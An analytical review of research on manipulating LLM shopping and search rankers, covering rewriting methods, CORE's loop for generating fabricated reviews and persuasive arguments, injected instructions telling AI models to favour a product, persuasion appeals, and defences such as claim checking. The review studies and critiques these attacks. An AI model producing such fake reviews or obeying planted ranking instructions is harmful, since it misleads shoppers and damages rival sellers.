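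The explanations are informed guesses, because the LLM is told which page won but not why. An engine's own model is no better at explaining its choices. Rules drawn from Gemini's explanations of Claude 3 Haiku's choices raised a page's share of Claude's answers to 30.5%, compared with 24.6% for rules drawn from Claude's own explanations. The better evidence for the rules is that pages gained visibility after rewriting.

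Many of the rules resemble ordinary editorial advice: cover the topic fully, cite sources, organise the text and keep a neutral tone. The rules for shopping questions also ask for pros and cons, model numbers and technical specifications. About 80% of the rules overlapped between engines, but only 35% to 40% overlapped between shopping questions and general ones.

Wu and colleagues tested the shopping rules on 416 questions from a public log of chatbot conversations, with five web pages for each. On Gemini, AutoGEO raised the rewritten page's share of the answer from 18.3% to 34.1%. Making the prose smoother, the best of the nine methods from the first GEO study, reached 23.0%. AutoGEO's improvement over this strongest older method was therefore 48% for shopping. The project page, *AutoGEO* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), advertises "up to 50.99%", which is the average over three sets of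 questions.

### Is it cooperative?

Wu and colleagues call AutoGEO cooperative because they say that, unlike attacks, it makes a page more visible without making the engine's answers worse. To check this, they had GPT-4o-mini score the answers on citation precision (whether the cited pages support the claims), citation recall (how many claims have a citation), clarity, and depth of analysis. The table shows the shopping results before and after rewriting.

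| Engine | Share of answer | Citation precision | Citation recall | Clarity | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 18.3 → 34.1 | 88.1 → 87.5 | 96.8 → 94.5 | 53.2 → 54.1 | 41.6 → 43.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.3 → 30.6 | 73.8 → 90.6 | 91.4 → 97.1 | 66.1 → 54.5 | 47.4 → 44.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.7 → 23.5 | 53.5 → 75.9 | 90.8 → 92.3 | 58.1 → 67.1 | 42.2 → 48.1 |

The Gemini row fits the claim fairly well, with small changes in both directions. The GPT-4o-mini row does not, because clarity fell by almost 12 points. A change that large is surprising when only one page in five is different. The paper may list some figures under the wrong engine, since GPT-4o-mini's scores after rewriting look like Gemini's before it, and Claude's after rewriting look like GPT-4o-mini's before it.

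On general research questions, Wu and colleagues compared AutoGEO with an injected instruction to use only the target page. With Gemini, the injection raised the page's share from 20.2% to 31.2% but lowered clarity by 1.0 point and depth by 1.6. AutoGEO raised the share to 43.8% and improved both scores. But AutoGEO does not preserve answer quality on every engine. With Claude on the same questions, it cut citation precision from 96.5% to 85.0%, a much larger loss than the injection caused with Gemini.

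These scores would also miss the harm that matters most to shoppers, which is being misled about which product to buy. Citation precision compares the answer with the cited page, so an answer that accurately repeats a seller's false claim gets a perfect score. None of the scores measures whether the pages that lost visibility described better products.

The rules call for factual accuracy, but the rewriter has only the page to check against, and its prompt permits any technique that helps the page rank. In one published example, AutoGEO turned a short introduction to some speech topics about euthanasia into a summary of the ethical and legal debate, most of which was not in the original. A model can add true background to an article on a well-known subject, but if it adds a specification to the listing for a little-known coffee machine, it is probably guessing. The cheaper version's training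 penalises lost or contradicted points, but not additions.

### LIVE-GEO: checking numbers against specifications

A platform can detect invented details only if it has a record of the true ones. In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) created such records for 80 fictional brands in unusual product categories. For each brand, a program generated specifications, a plain description and seven reviews. Five rewriting methods, including E-GEO, then each produced an alternative version. All six versions went online as separate products with the same specifications and almost the same price.

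The site, called LIVE-GEO, accepts rewrites from anyone. A program rejects files that change protected fields or contain links, scripts or hidden characters. A classifier called JEV then screens for malicious content, and the researchers read whatever remains. Finally, JEV checks the description for numerical faithfulness, which requires every concrete number to be consistent with the specifications and supported by them. Converted units and values that follow from the specifications are acceptable.

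JEV flagged 86 of the 400 rewritten descriptions, including all 80 from Statistics Addition. That prompt, from the first GEO study, permits hypothetical data, and one of its descriptions included an "18% improvement in heat retention" that appeared nowhere in the specifications. JEV flagged only two of E-GEO's 80 descriptions. In a sample of 50 descriptions, JEV's verdicts all matched the majority verdicts of three human reviewers, but every flagged case in the sample came from Statistics Addition, so it hardly tested subtler errors. On 194 harder cases from other collections, JEV was right 91% of the time.

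Flagging a product does not by itself change its rank, and the invented figures improved rankings when no further action was taken. On ChatGPT, descriptions rewritten with Statistics Addition had an average rank of 3.18 in a list of six, while the original versions averaged 5.28. When Kong and colleagues moved flagged products below unflagged ones, the Statistics Addition versions fell to last place for almost every brand.

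### How much of the gain survived

Three engines (ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini) opened the live pages and ranked each brand's six products. Five other models ranked the products using the same text, supplied directly as in a laboratory test. The table compares E-GEO's versions with the originals.

| Ranker | Original, average rank | E-GEO, average rank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, text | 5.00 | 3.65 | 1.35 |
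| DeepSeek V4 Pro, text | 5.36 | 3.55 | 1.81 |
| Kimi K2.6, text | 5.19 | 2.79 | 2.40 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, text | 4.45 | 3.34 | 1.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, text | 1.85 | 1.91 | −0.06 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-6), live | 5.28 | 2.96 | 2.32 |
| Grok, live | 5.84 | 3.01 | 2.83 |
| Gemini 3.6 Thinking, live | 4.88 | 3.25 | 1.63 |

E-GEO still outperformed the original on all three live engines. Kong and colleagues conclude more cautiously that, for the five methods together, part of the average gain persists but most of the gains for individual brands do not. Pairs of live engines agreed on the best product for only 49% to 66% of brands. The study cannot isolate the effect of using live pages, because no model ranked both those pages and the supplied text.

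The differences in the table also overstate what a seller could expect. If all five rewrites beat the original and did equally well against each other, each would average third place, three places above the original in sixth. E-GEO's live results are close to third place, about as good as an average rewrite, and it came first for only 5% to 8% of brands. CORE, a method some of the same researchers had developed, took most of the first places after a final round of tuning on ChatGPT's own rankings.

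Each method rewrote the text of the seven customer reviews as well as the descriptions, so the test did not measure the effect of descriptions alone. An honest seller cannot rewrite customer reviews. JEV did not check the reviews for invented numbers. The engines received the page addresses, so they did not have to find the products.

When the products were identical, small details had a large effect on rankings. When Kong and colleagues let prices vary by up to 0.2% either way, the original description's average rank on ChatGPT improved by 0.59 places and E-GEO's worsened by 0.54. Real competing products differ far more in price and features, so wording has less effect on their ranking. Unlike the other text rankers, Claude Sonnet 5.5 usually put either the original or E-GEO's version first and CORE's last.

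### An honest rewrite of a coffee machine listing

Suppose the small manufacturer sells a machine called the Marlow Mini, with this description:

> Marlow Mini. Drip machine, 650 W. Tank 0.6 l. Width 14 cm. Removable filter basket. One-year warranty. $79.

An honest rewrite could read:

> The Marlow Mini is a $79 drip coffee machine for small kitchens. It is 14 cm wide, and its 0.6-litre tank holds enough water for four 150 ml cups. The filter basket lifts out for cleaning. The machine uses 650 W and has a one-year warranty. It does not make espresso.

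E-GEO's results suggest that it helps to name the type of product and a likely use in the opening sentence, and to link the tank to the number of cups, because its revised prompts converged on summaries, use cases and answers to buyers' questions. The bullet points might improve the ranking by about a quarter of a place. The exact specifications and clear structure fit AutoGEO's shopping rules, as does the line about espresso, because the rules include giving pros and cons. LIVE-GEO did not test such edits separately, but its experiment suggests that a fuller description can beat a bare one on the live engines when the products are otherwise the same.

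The new figure of four cups would pass LIVE-GEO's check because it follows from the size of the tank. The check would flag "Brews 30% faster" because the specifications contain no brewing time. "Brews much faster than its rivals" is also unsupported, but it would pass because the check covers only numbers.

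## Persuasive arguments and invented reviews

A phrase such as "Brews much faster than its rivals" can persuade a model without containing any instruction or odd characters. A seller could go further and add a full argument for the product, such as a comparison that favours it or a glowing review from an invented customer. Jin and colleagues automated both in a method called CORE (Controlling Output Rankings in Generative Engines), which moved the last of ten products to first place about 80% of the time. A second team, including three of the same researchers, later tested these attacks on a smaller model and found them much less effective.

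### Draft, test, revise

One version of CORE optimises a string on a small open model that stands in for the commercial one, with the modest results described earlier. The other version needs no access to any model's weights. It works in a loop:

1. An LLM receives the shopper's query, the ten candidate listings and the name of the target product, and drafts a text in the target's favour.
2. A program adds the draft to the target's listing and has the ranker order the ten products.
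3. An LLM compares this order with the desired one and, if they differ too much, revises the draft.
4. The loop repeats until the two orders are similar enough (0.7 on the researchers' scale) or the allowed number of attempts runs out.

Jin and colleagues prompt a model to draft either an argument or a review. The argument, which they call "reasoning-based" content, must compare the target with the alternatives step by step. The review must be short and in the past tense, written "as if you had purchased and compared the product with alternatives". In the main tests, the model being attacked also wrote and revised the drafts. Arguments took between three and five rounds on average and cost one to six cents per product.

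The published example of an argument is laid out like a chatbot's buying guide. It explains the types of air fryer, lists features to look for, names one product as the best available and ends with a recommendation to buy it. Jin and colleagues designed the text to match the ranker's own reasoning, building on findings that step-by-step reasoning strongly shapes a model's decisions. That match may be why the text works, but a simpler explanation is that it gives the ranker a finished answer to repeat, much like the injections that echoed the shopper's question. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

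Like the search for optimised strings, the loop uses the shopper's exact query and a fixed set of rival listings, neither of which a real seller can count on.

### ProductBench and the 80% figure

To test CORE, Jin and colleagues built ProductBench, a collection of 200 products in each of 15 Amazon categories. They ran an Amazon search for each product and saved the names, prices, descriptions and ratings of the top ten results. The target product was always the last of the ten.

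With the more successful form of text, CORE moved the target into the top five in 91.4% of trials, the top three in 86.6% and first place in 80.3%. These are averages over all 15 categories and four models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3. Results varied little by category.

The paper reports that the target never reached the top five without help, but it also describes "the original ranking as the baseline". If that means Amazon's order, the result is true by definition, because the target was tenth in that order, and it doesn't show how the models rank the unaltered listings.

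Jin and colleagues describe the effect of position with a simple formula:

log Pr(product ranks first) = content score − λ × position + constant

They use λ = 0.3 as an example and did not estimate it from their data. At that value, moving a product from first to tenth position multiplies its chance by e^(−2.7), or about 1/15. Added text therefore has to raise the tenth product's content score by 2.7 to bring it level with an equally good product in first position. In the same example, they put the tenth product's chance of ranking first at up to 5%.

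### Arguments compared with strings and injections

In three categories, Jin and colleagues also tested four earlier methods: Kumar and Lakkaraju's STS, Pfrommer and colleagues' automated injections, StealthRank and RAF. The table shows how often the target came first in the Home & Kitchen category.

| Added text | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE argument | 81.0% | 77.5% | 83.5% | 77.0% |
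| CORE review | 79.0% | 83.5% | 82.0% | 78.5% |
| RAF | 44.0% | 46.0% | 48.5% | 41.0% |
| StealthRank | 42.0% | 40.0% | 43.5% | 38.5% |
| Automated injections | 34.0% | 29.5% | 34.5% | 29.5% |
| CORE string | 33.0% | 31.0% | 34.0% | 30.5% |
| STS | 32.5% | 31.5% | 33.5% | 30.0% |

Arguments and reviews did far better than everything else, but the comparison favours them. CORE revised each text using the rankings of the model being tested. The earlier methods instead produced their texts with Llama-3.1-8B, and Jin and colleagues then tested those texts on the commercial models.

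A fairer comparison takes the texts CORE generated for GPT-4o and applies them unchanged to the other three models. Arguments moved the target product to first place in 55% to 63% of trials, and reviews did so in 58% to 68%. Both still beat RAF, the best of the earlier methods, but their lead shrank from about 35 percentage points to between 10 and 22. Some of the remaining lead may come from the model used to write the texts, since GPT-4o is much more capable than Llama-3.1-8B.

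Revision affects the results, but less than the form of the text does. When Jin and colleagues lowered the similarity threshold for ending the revision loop from 0.7 to 0.5, reviews reached first place on GPT-4o in 62% of trials instead of 79%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 made no difference. They did not report a separate result for first drafts.

Reviews are also the least conspicuous of CORE's three kinds of text. Their average perplexity was about 32, compared with 31 for the original listings, 72 for arguments and 1,500 for strings. Twenty volunteers judged 18% of the reviews to be manipulated, not much more than the 12% for unaltered listings.

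### The same attacks on a smaller model

*SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used CORE's published code to create attacks for testing a defence. The researchers took 480 queries from six of ProductBench's categories and added 96 questions from MS MARCO, a public collection of search questions and web passages. GPT-4o-mini wrote, revised and ranked the texts. The target was again the last candidate.

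| Target's final position | No attack | Argument | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top three | 16.5% | 47.0% | 66.7% |
| First | not reported | 32.8% | 55.6% |

The 16.5% figure without an attack combines two very different groups. The last product reached the top three 7.1% of the time for the Amazon queries, while the last passage did so 63.5% of the time for the web questions. With an attack, the Amazon products reached the top three about half the time, averaged over arguments and reviews.

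The web result also casts doubt on one of CORE's tests. Jin and colleagues report that arguments moved the last of ten MS MARCO passages into GPT-4o's top three for 86% of queries, which they take as evidence that CORE works outside shopping. They don't report how often the unaltered passages reached the top three. If GPT-4o ranks them roughly as GPT-4o-mini does, most would have done so without the arguments.

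For products, the most obvious of several possible causes of the gap between about half and nearly 90% is the difference in models. GPT-4o-mini may write weaker arguments than GPT-4o, and it may also be harder to persuade. The test cannot separate these explanations because GPT-4o-mini played every role.

The number of attempts allowed may also have differed. Yu and colleagues allowed five, the limit in CORE's code. Jin and colleagues don't state their limit, but their loop averaged 4.6 rounds on Gemini. With a limit of five, most runs would have used all or nearly all of their attempts, so the original experiments may have allowed more.

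Chance could have raised the original figures too. Jin and colleagues used the models' default settings, under which the same prompt can produce different rankings. Suppose a draft has a 40% chance of reaching the top three in any one run. Over five runs, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, even if the revisions have no effect. A loop that stops at the first good ranking will therefore sometimes stop at a lucky one. Running the ranker again with the finished text would remove this effect, but the paper doesn't report whether Jin and colleagues did so. Yu and colleagues set the ranker's temperature, which controls random variation, to zero, so chance should have mattered much less in their results.

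The lower figures are the better guide for someone using GPT-4o-mini. Yu and colleagues also had little reason to understate the attacks, because a defence looks more useful when the threat is serious. Yu's co-author Haohan Wang, who also worked on CORE, is affiliated with TopCited.ai, a company that uses the defence.

Neither study tested models released after 2025, so they don't show how current models would respond. Later evidence is mixed. In the LIVE-GEO experiment, CORE's texts did well on live engines but badly with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

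### Why length matters

In the test by Yu and colleagues, listings with a CORE attack had a median length of 4,444 characters, compared with 1,240 for honest ones. When the researchers cut the attacked listings to the length of honest ones, the target reached the top three in 17.5% to 19% of trials, down from 51% with the full texts on the same queries.

This does not prove that length itself improves a listing's rank. Shortening a listing can remove the argument's conclusion, and in these tests it also removed part of the original product description. A better test would compare each attack with neutral text of the same length, but neither team made that comparison.

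Texts written to be short did little better. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write passages of about 120 to 220 words for 120 Amazon queries, without any revision. Passages with invented certifications and expert endorsements moved four products into the top three, and those with invented ratings and bestseller claims moved five. Crude keyword stuffing, using a block of repeated search terms, moved 14.

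In three rounds, the full loop produced a review that moved an engine hose made by Gates from tenth place to first. The supposed customer claims to have tried several brands and says that a named rival's hose "failed under pressure and high heat situations". GPT-4o-mini generated this claim without any testing, so the defect in a real company's product is made up.

### Which sales appeals work on a model

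CORE's texts combine many kinds of persuasion, so it is difficult to tell which ones move the ranking. In *Bias Beware*, Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025) tested ten appeals one at a time. Marketers use all ten to exploit cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in judgement. "Social proof", for example, means telling buyers that many others have already chosen the product.

The products were the ten fictitious coffee machines from Kumar and Lakkaraju's experiment and similar sets of cameras and books. For each appeal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote one product's description and paraphrased the other nine, so that the target would not stand out just because its text was new. The recommender then answered a general request for suggestions. Filandrianos and colleagues shuffled the order of the products, unlike in CORE's tests, and ran each test 100 times on six models: three Llama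 models of different sizes, Mistral Large 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Four appeals had a consistent effect. The table shows the change in how often a model recommended the product, in percentage points, from the least to the most affected model.

| Appeal | Coffee machines | Cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Social proof ("our best-selling product") | +9.8 to +20.3 | +14.2 to +22.4 |
| Discount | +9.5 to +37.4 | +17.5 to +22.3 |
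| Scarcity ("only a few left") | −13.5 to −22.0 | −17.3 to −22.6 |
| Exclusivity (for a select group) | −23.7 to −30.1 | −16.3 to −46.0 |

The table omits three cases in which the recommendation rate did not change significantly: Mistral with social proof for coffee machines, Mistral with scarcity for cameras, and Claude 3.7 with scarcity for coffee machines. In all three, the product's position in the list still changed in the expected direction.

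The other appeals had no consistent effect. For instance, an expert's endorsement raised the rate for some coffee machines by 15 points on the smallest Llama model and lowered it for one machine by 20 points on Claude 3.7. Stories, comparisons with a worse option and appeals to the buyer's identity were similarly unpredictable.

Filandrianos and colleagues call the harm from scarcity and exclusivity appeals surprising, since both are known to work on people. The models may be taking the words literally. A product that is nearly sold out, or meant for a select few, is a less useful suggestion for a shopper who has given no details. "Only a few left" may also create some urgency for a person who could miss the chance to buy, but a model writing a list isn't making a purchase.

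The averages overstate the typical effect because they include only products whose rate changed significantly. On Claude 3.7, the 37.4-point gain from a discount is an average over five of the ten coffee machines. If the rates for the other five did not change, the average gain across all ten would be 18.7 points.

Adding one blunt sentence to a product description often worked better than carefully rewriting it. When marketing experts ended a coffee machine's description with "This is the most popular choice among customers!", its recommendation rate rose by 22 to 42 percentage points, depending on the AI model. The researchers tested the sentence on each of ten machines in turn, so it was false for at least nine of them.

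They also compared advertising a discount with actually halving the price. The advertised discounts averaged 26% and left the listed price unchanged, while the halved price appeared without comment. For coffee machines, the advertised discount raised the recommendation rate at least as much as the halved price did on every model. On Claude 3.7, the advertised discount raised the rate by 37.4 points and the real price cut raised it by 1.3, although these averages do not cover the same set of products. The result suggests that a seller may gain more from advertising a discount than from lowering the price, but the shopper had mentioned no budget, so the request gave little reason to favour a low price.

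Filandrianos and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither solved the problem. With its extended reasoning mode on, Claude 3.7 still recommended products with social proof about 15 points more often. A system prompt telling the models to focus on product features and the user's request still left gains of 13 to 38 points. A platform cannot simply delete persuasive phrases either, because a real discount is useful information.

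On real Amazon listings for laptops and dog toys, the effects went in the same direction but were weaker and involved fewer products. With Claude 3.5, social proof raised the recommendation rates of three laptops from 12% to 30%, 2% to 13%, and 12% to 32%. The researchers suggest that the effects were weaker because real descriptions are several times longer, so one added claim makes up less of the text, and because many already contain sales language. These reasons may also help explain why short bestseller claims had so little effect on the Amazon listings that Yu and colleagues used.

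### Does CORE help small businesses?

Jin and colleagues present their work partly as a response to unfairness. If a shopping assistant mostly repeats the order of the search results, low-ranked products from small businesses and independent creators stay invisible. Jin and colleagues describe CORE as a possible way to make these products more visible, but acknowledge that it also creates a risk of manipulation.

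The concern about position is reasonable, but ProductBench doesn't test whether CORE helps small businesses. It has no data on seller size, and a product can rank tenth for many reasons, including being a poor match for the query. In the hose example, the product that rose from tenth place came from Gates, a multinational manufacturer, and the rivals it overtook included a much less familiar brand, Dasbecan. CORE costs a few cents per product, so large companies can use it as easily as small ones.

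If several sellers use adversarial text, the original order matters again. For each query, Jin and colleagues assigned a string, an argument and a review to the top three products, one per product, and tested all six arrangements. The table shows how often each product came first on GPT-4o.

| Order of the three products | String | Argument | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| String, argument, review | 4.0% | 38.0% | 58.0% |
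| String, review, argument | 2.5% | 31.5% | 66.0% |
| Argument, string, review | 5.5% | 68.0% | 26.5% |
| Argument, review, string | 6.0% | 64.0% | 30.0% |
| Review, string, argument | 7.5% | 19.0% | 73.5% |
| Review, argument, string | 5.5% | 19.5% | 75.0% |

The string almost never won, even when it appeared first. Between the argument and the review, the earlier one usually won in five of the six orders. A small business near the bottom of the results could therefore gain by adding such a text while its rivals do nothing, but it would lose much of that advantage once the sellers above it added their own.

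A more basic objection is that all of CORE's reviews are false. CORE prompts a language model to describe a purchase that never took place, then revises the text repeatedly until the ranking improves. In the published air fryer example, the reviewer claims six months of testing, mentions a spouse and a picky teenager, and criticises several competing brands by name. Besides breaking any rules on fake reviews, this misleads shoppers about the evidence for the product. An unfair search order harms small sellers, but a false review shifts that harm to shoppers and to the makers of the products it criticises, who may also be small.

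Arguments are easier to defend, because a seller can compare products honestly. The maker of the Marlow Mini could publish a table of widths and prices, and point out that its machine is narrower than two named rivals but does not make espresso. CORE's prompt for arguments, however, requests only reasons why the target is the best match, and no step in the loop checks the claims. Neither Jin and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues tested arguments limited to facts from the listings, so it is unknown how much of the effect an honest seller could achieve.

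## Adversarial and non-adversarial methods tested side by side

The experiments described so far used different products, prompts, models and measures, so their results can't show whether an invented review works better than a tidy rewrite, or by how much. In 2026, two studies tested attacks and ordinary rewriting in the same way, and a third compared misleading pages with truthful ones. The results don't support simply ranking the attacks first.

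### Fifteen methods in one benchmark

The broadest comparison, the 2026 GEO-Bench by Nimase and colleagues, tests 15 methods on 729 items, mostly products, from five earlier collections. (The 2023 GEO-bench is a different work, a collection of questions.) The ranker receives a plain request ("I am looking for a" followed by the product type) and a list of at most ten items. Every item takes a turn as the target, so the results don't depend on the researchers' choice of target.

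The score is again the normalised gain, which is the rise in rank divided by the greatest rise possible in the list. An unlisted target counts as one place below last. In a list of ten, a product that rises from eighth to fifth scores 3/9, or 0.33, and an average gain of 0.1 is a little under one place.

Five of the methods are adversarial. Three are the string optimisers STS, RAF and StealthRank. The other two add ordinary sentences to the end of a description. In "Zero-Shot", an LLM writes a persuasive passage in one attempt, while TAP improves such passages with the kind of automated search that Pfrommer and colleagues used for injections.

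The ten white-hat methods are the rewriting styles from C-SEO Bench. GPT-4o-mini rewrites the whole description in a set style without contact with the ranker. "White-hat" here means only that the seller doesn't have access to the ranker, so the rewritten text may still be dishonest. Eight of the styles come from the first GEO study, whose prompts for adding quotations and statistics allowed invented material.

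The benchmark also measures how easily a platform could detect each method. A keyword filter looks for 78 promotional words and phrases, such as "best" and "top choice". A second filter uses an LLM judge to check whether a description contains content meant to influence a ranking system instead of informing a buyer. Both filters wrongly flag 6% of the original descriptions. The last column of the table shows the average gain on Llama-3.1-8B if the platform restores the original text whenever the judge flags a change.

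| Method | Gain, Llama-3.1-8B | Gain, GPT-4o-mini | Flagged by keywords | Flagged by judge | Gain left after judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS (30 targets only) | 0.013 | −0.002 | 3% | 100% | 0.000 |
| RAF | 0.026 | 0.013 | 21% | 55% | −0.002 |
| StealthRank | 0.031 | 0.034 | 54% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Zero-Shot | 0.053 | 0.053 | 37% | 15% | 0.046 |
| TAP | 0.179 | 0.096 | 44% | 60% | 0.074 |
| General improvement | 0.125 | 0.082 | 74% | 31% | 0.108 |
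| Quotations | 0.105 | 0.071 | 40% | 76% | 0.020 |
| Citations | 0.098 | 0.070 | 42% | 63% | 0.030 |
| Statistics | 0.090 | 0.048 | 19% | 74% | 0.021 |
| Authoritative tone | 0.083 | 0.048 | 31% | 10% | 0.078 |
| Summary at the top | 0.079 | 0.079 | 39% | 18% | 0.075 |
| Fluency, simple language, technical terms, unique words | −0.01 to 0.02 | −0.01 to 0.01 | 7% to 21% | not reported | not reported |

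The four styles in the last row gain at most 0.03 on any of the four LLM rankers in the benchmark. They mainly reword a description, whereas most of the six better styles add something to it, such as a quotation or a summary. Among the six, the authoritative tone is an exception because it gains 0.083 mainly by sounding more certain.

TAP has the highest average gain, about 1.6 places in a list of ten, compared with 1.1 for the general improvement. The difference is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and on GPT-4o-mini the two are almost level. TAP also has the advantage of being the only method that tests its passages on the ranker under the same prompt as the final test, with an average of 74 trial rankings per target. Zero-Shot, which uses the same model to write the same kind of passage without any trials, gains less than a third as much as TAP.

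Zero-Shot is therefore the fairer counterpart to the white-hat styles. GPT-4o-mini wrote the text in both cases. On Llama-3.1-8B, the Zero-Shot passages gained 0.042, while the ten white-hat styles gained about 0.06 on average. Adversarial intent gave no advantage when neither kind of method could learn from the ranker. In the examples that Nimase and colleagues print, TAP's passage and the authoritative-tone rewrite both read like advertising copy.

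Adversarial texts aren't always easier to detect than white-hat ones, either. The judge flags about three-quarters of the white-hat texts with added quotations or statistics, but only 15% of Zero-Shot's adversarial passages. The keyword filter flags 74% of texts in the general improvement style, the most effective white-hat style, although its list includes words such as "first" and "must" that an honest description could easily contain.

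The gains depend heavily on the ranker and the products. The general improvement scores 0.279 on Mistral-7B, more than three times its score on GPT-4o-mini. TAP gains 0.32 on the largest collection of products but only 0.05 on the three invented catalogues released with the coffee machine experiment. No method gains more than 0.063 on those catalogues.

Nimase and colleagues also tested a cross-encoder, a small model that scores how well each product matches the query, one product at a time. Added quotations lowered the target's rank with this model (−0.103), and statistics lowered it slightly. A summary at the top, which repeats the type of product, raised it by 0.288, far more than with most of the LLMs. If an engine used such a model to select candidates for the LLM, quotations that would have raised a page's rank with the LLM could keep the page from reaching it.

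### Rewrites and short additions on Amazon listings

In the same study that retested CORE, Yu and colleagues applied the nine rewrites from the first GEO study to 480 Amazon listings, with GPT-4o-mini as both writer and ranker. The target was again the last candidate, and 7.1% of targets ranked in the top three before any rewriting. After a single rewrite, the figure was between 7.1% and 8.7%, depending on the method. Simplifying the language gave the best result, putting about eight more products out of 480 in the top three.

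Before computing any results, Yu and colleagues classed five of the nine methods (quotations, citations, statistics, an authoritative tone and keyword stuffing) as manipulative because they fabricate or inflate content. They classed the other four, which change only style, as legitimate. The table shows how often each of these rewrites, and each of the six kinds of short, unrevised additions mentioned earlier, moved a product into the top three from below.

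| Change to the listing | Attempts | Moved into the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Five manipulative rewrites | 2,400 | 51 (2.1%) |
| Four stylistic rewrites | 1,920 | 44 (2.3%) |
| Added: invented certifications and endorsements | 120 | 4 (3.3%) |
| Added: invented ratings and bestseller claims | 120 | 5 (4.2%) |
| Added: implausibly good specifications | 120 | 5 (4.2%) |
| Added: mild mixture of persuasive claims | 120 | 6 (5.0%) |
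| Added: long list of uses | 120 | 6 (5.0%) |
| Added: block of repeated search terms | 120 | 14 (11.7%) |

In this test, the manipulative rewrites had no advantage over the stylistic ones. The small numbers in the first two rows overstate the benefit, because some rewrites pushed products out of the top three. Based on the reported rates, about 40 manipulative rewrites and 28 stylistic ones did this, leaving net gains of roughly 11 and 16 products respectively.

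The short additions did somewhat better than the rewrites, but their writer also received the shopper's search query, while the rewriter saw only the product description. Keyword stuffing done as a rewrite moved 8 of 480 products into the top three, one-seventh of the success rate of an added block of search terms. The rewriter's lack of the query probably explains much of that difference.

CORE's arguments and reviews moved about 46% of the Amazon products into the top three. Yu and colleagues observe that one-shot rewrites and additions moved rankings far less than these texts, which CORE optimised over several rounds. The comparison therefore varies both the kind of text and the effort spent on it. CORE's writer also knew the rival listings, whereas the rewrites were produced without that information.

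The two studies seem to disagree about quotations and statistics. Both used GPT-4o-mini as a ranker and prompts from the same source, but adding quotations raised items by about two-thirds of a place in GEO-Bench and had almost no effect on Amazon. Part of the difference comes from how gains were measured. A rise from tenth to ninth counts as a gain in GEO-Bench but not in a count of the top three. The fixed last position also put the Amazon products at a disadvantage that a modest improvement might not overcome. The Amazon listings are also long, whereas Nimase and colleagues used shortened descriptions in two of their collections, where an added quotation made up more of the text.

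### Seven ways to mislead a recommendation agent

*SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared misleading texts with truthful ones of the same form, which neither of these studies did. It used 600 shopping requests for six types of product, such as baby monitors, office chairs and tools that transcribe meetings. The researchers used ChatGPT's shopping research mode to find about 20 candidate products per request, along with web pages about them. They then replaced the product names with invented ones, which prevented the models from relying on brand information learned in training.

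For each request, they chose three target products that were not among the best matches. GPT-5.5 judged that 97% of the targets failed at least one of the shopper's firm requirements. Two human checkers agreed with GPT-5.5 on whether a product met a requirement only 75% to 79% of the time, so some targets may have been better matches than it judged.

GPT-5.5 then wrote a ten-line seller's page for each target. In one case, the shopper needs a transcription tool whose cheapest paid plan includes single sign-on (one login for all of a company's software). The target's cheapest paid plan doesn't include it, and the truthful version of the page states that it doesn't. Each misleading version changes only certain lines. The tested model reads the page along with 21 other documents.

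The table shows how often the target reached the model's top three, in percent. The first seven changes are the ingredients that Wen and colleagues tested one at a time.

| Seller's page | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B | Devstral Small 2 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 3.4 | 8.1 | 12.7 | 4.6 |
| Claims to meet the failed requirement | 44.8 | 66.0 | 74.0 | 56.8 |
| Leaves out the flaw | 68.9 | 55.3 | 80.4 | 67.8 |
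| Adds praise of little relevance, such as awards | 42.2 | 28.8 | 71.4 | 42.9 |
| Poses as an independent guide | 47.3 | 49.1 | 83.1 | 54.4 |
| Adds vague benchmark or expert language | 52.2 | 49.2 | 78.2 | 66.7 |
| Makes the product more prominent | 62.5 | 72.8 | 85.6 | 70.9 |
| Instructs AI models to favour the product | 19.2 | 21.7 | 83.2 | 42.4 |
| All seven, diagnostic version | 29.8 | 35.5 | 92.2 | 63.4 |
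| All seven, realistic version | 79.7 | 76.2 | 95.9 | 62.8 |
| Comparison note that omits the flaw | 84.0 | 82.2 | 91.6 | 82.3 |

Every ingredient helped on every model, but instructions to the model helped least on three of the four. This is partly because the test prompt told the models to ignore instructions inside the documents, though Devstral was still highly susceptible to them. Wen and colleagues also tested a more forceful version of this warning as a defence, but it had little effect on the realistic pages as a group, most of which contain no instructions. Requiring the model to check each product's claims against the documents before ranking worked much better, and on Qwen it cut the targets' average rate from 78% to 39%.

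Leaving out the flaw was among the strongest changes, even though it requires no false statement, hidden command or odd wording. Ordinary product pages routinely leave out flaws. For example, a page for a drip coffee machine may not mention that the machine can't make espresso, which is a flaw for a shopper who wants espresso.

Making the product more prominent was the strongest single ingredient on three models and the second strongest on Gemma. By design, the page still stated the flaw. The added text can contain strong claims, although the ingredient's name suggests harmless formatting such as headings and an FAQ. The one page that Wen and colleagues print in full includes an FAQ question about whether the product is a top choice for this request, with the answer yes. Such text gives the model a ready-made answer. The experiment doesn't show how a clearly laid-out page would do without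 these claims.

Adding more ingredients did not reliably help. On Gemma, the diagnostic page with all seven ingredients did worse than six of the seven did individually, but the realistic page with the same seven reached 79.7%. The two versions differ in wording and form, so knowing which ingredients a page contains does little to predict how well it will work. Wen and colleagues conclude that coherence matters more, because the realistic pages read like a buyer's guide or comparison note that a model might rely on.

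In their analysis of Gemma's answers, the flawed target product reached the top three 93% of the time when the model failed to notice the flaw, and 59% of the time even when it recognised the flaw. Harm to the shopper was less uniform than these rates suggest. For the first three models, a realistic attack lowered the chance that the top three included one of the best products by only 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points on average, but the first-place product failed a firm requirement far more often.

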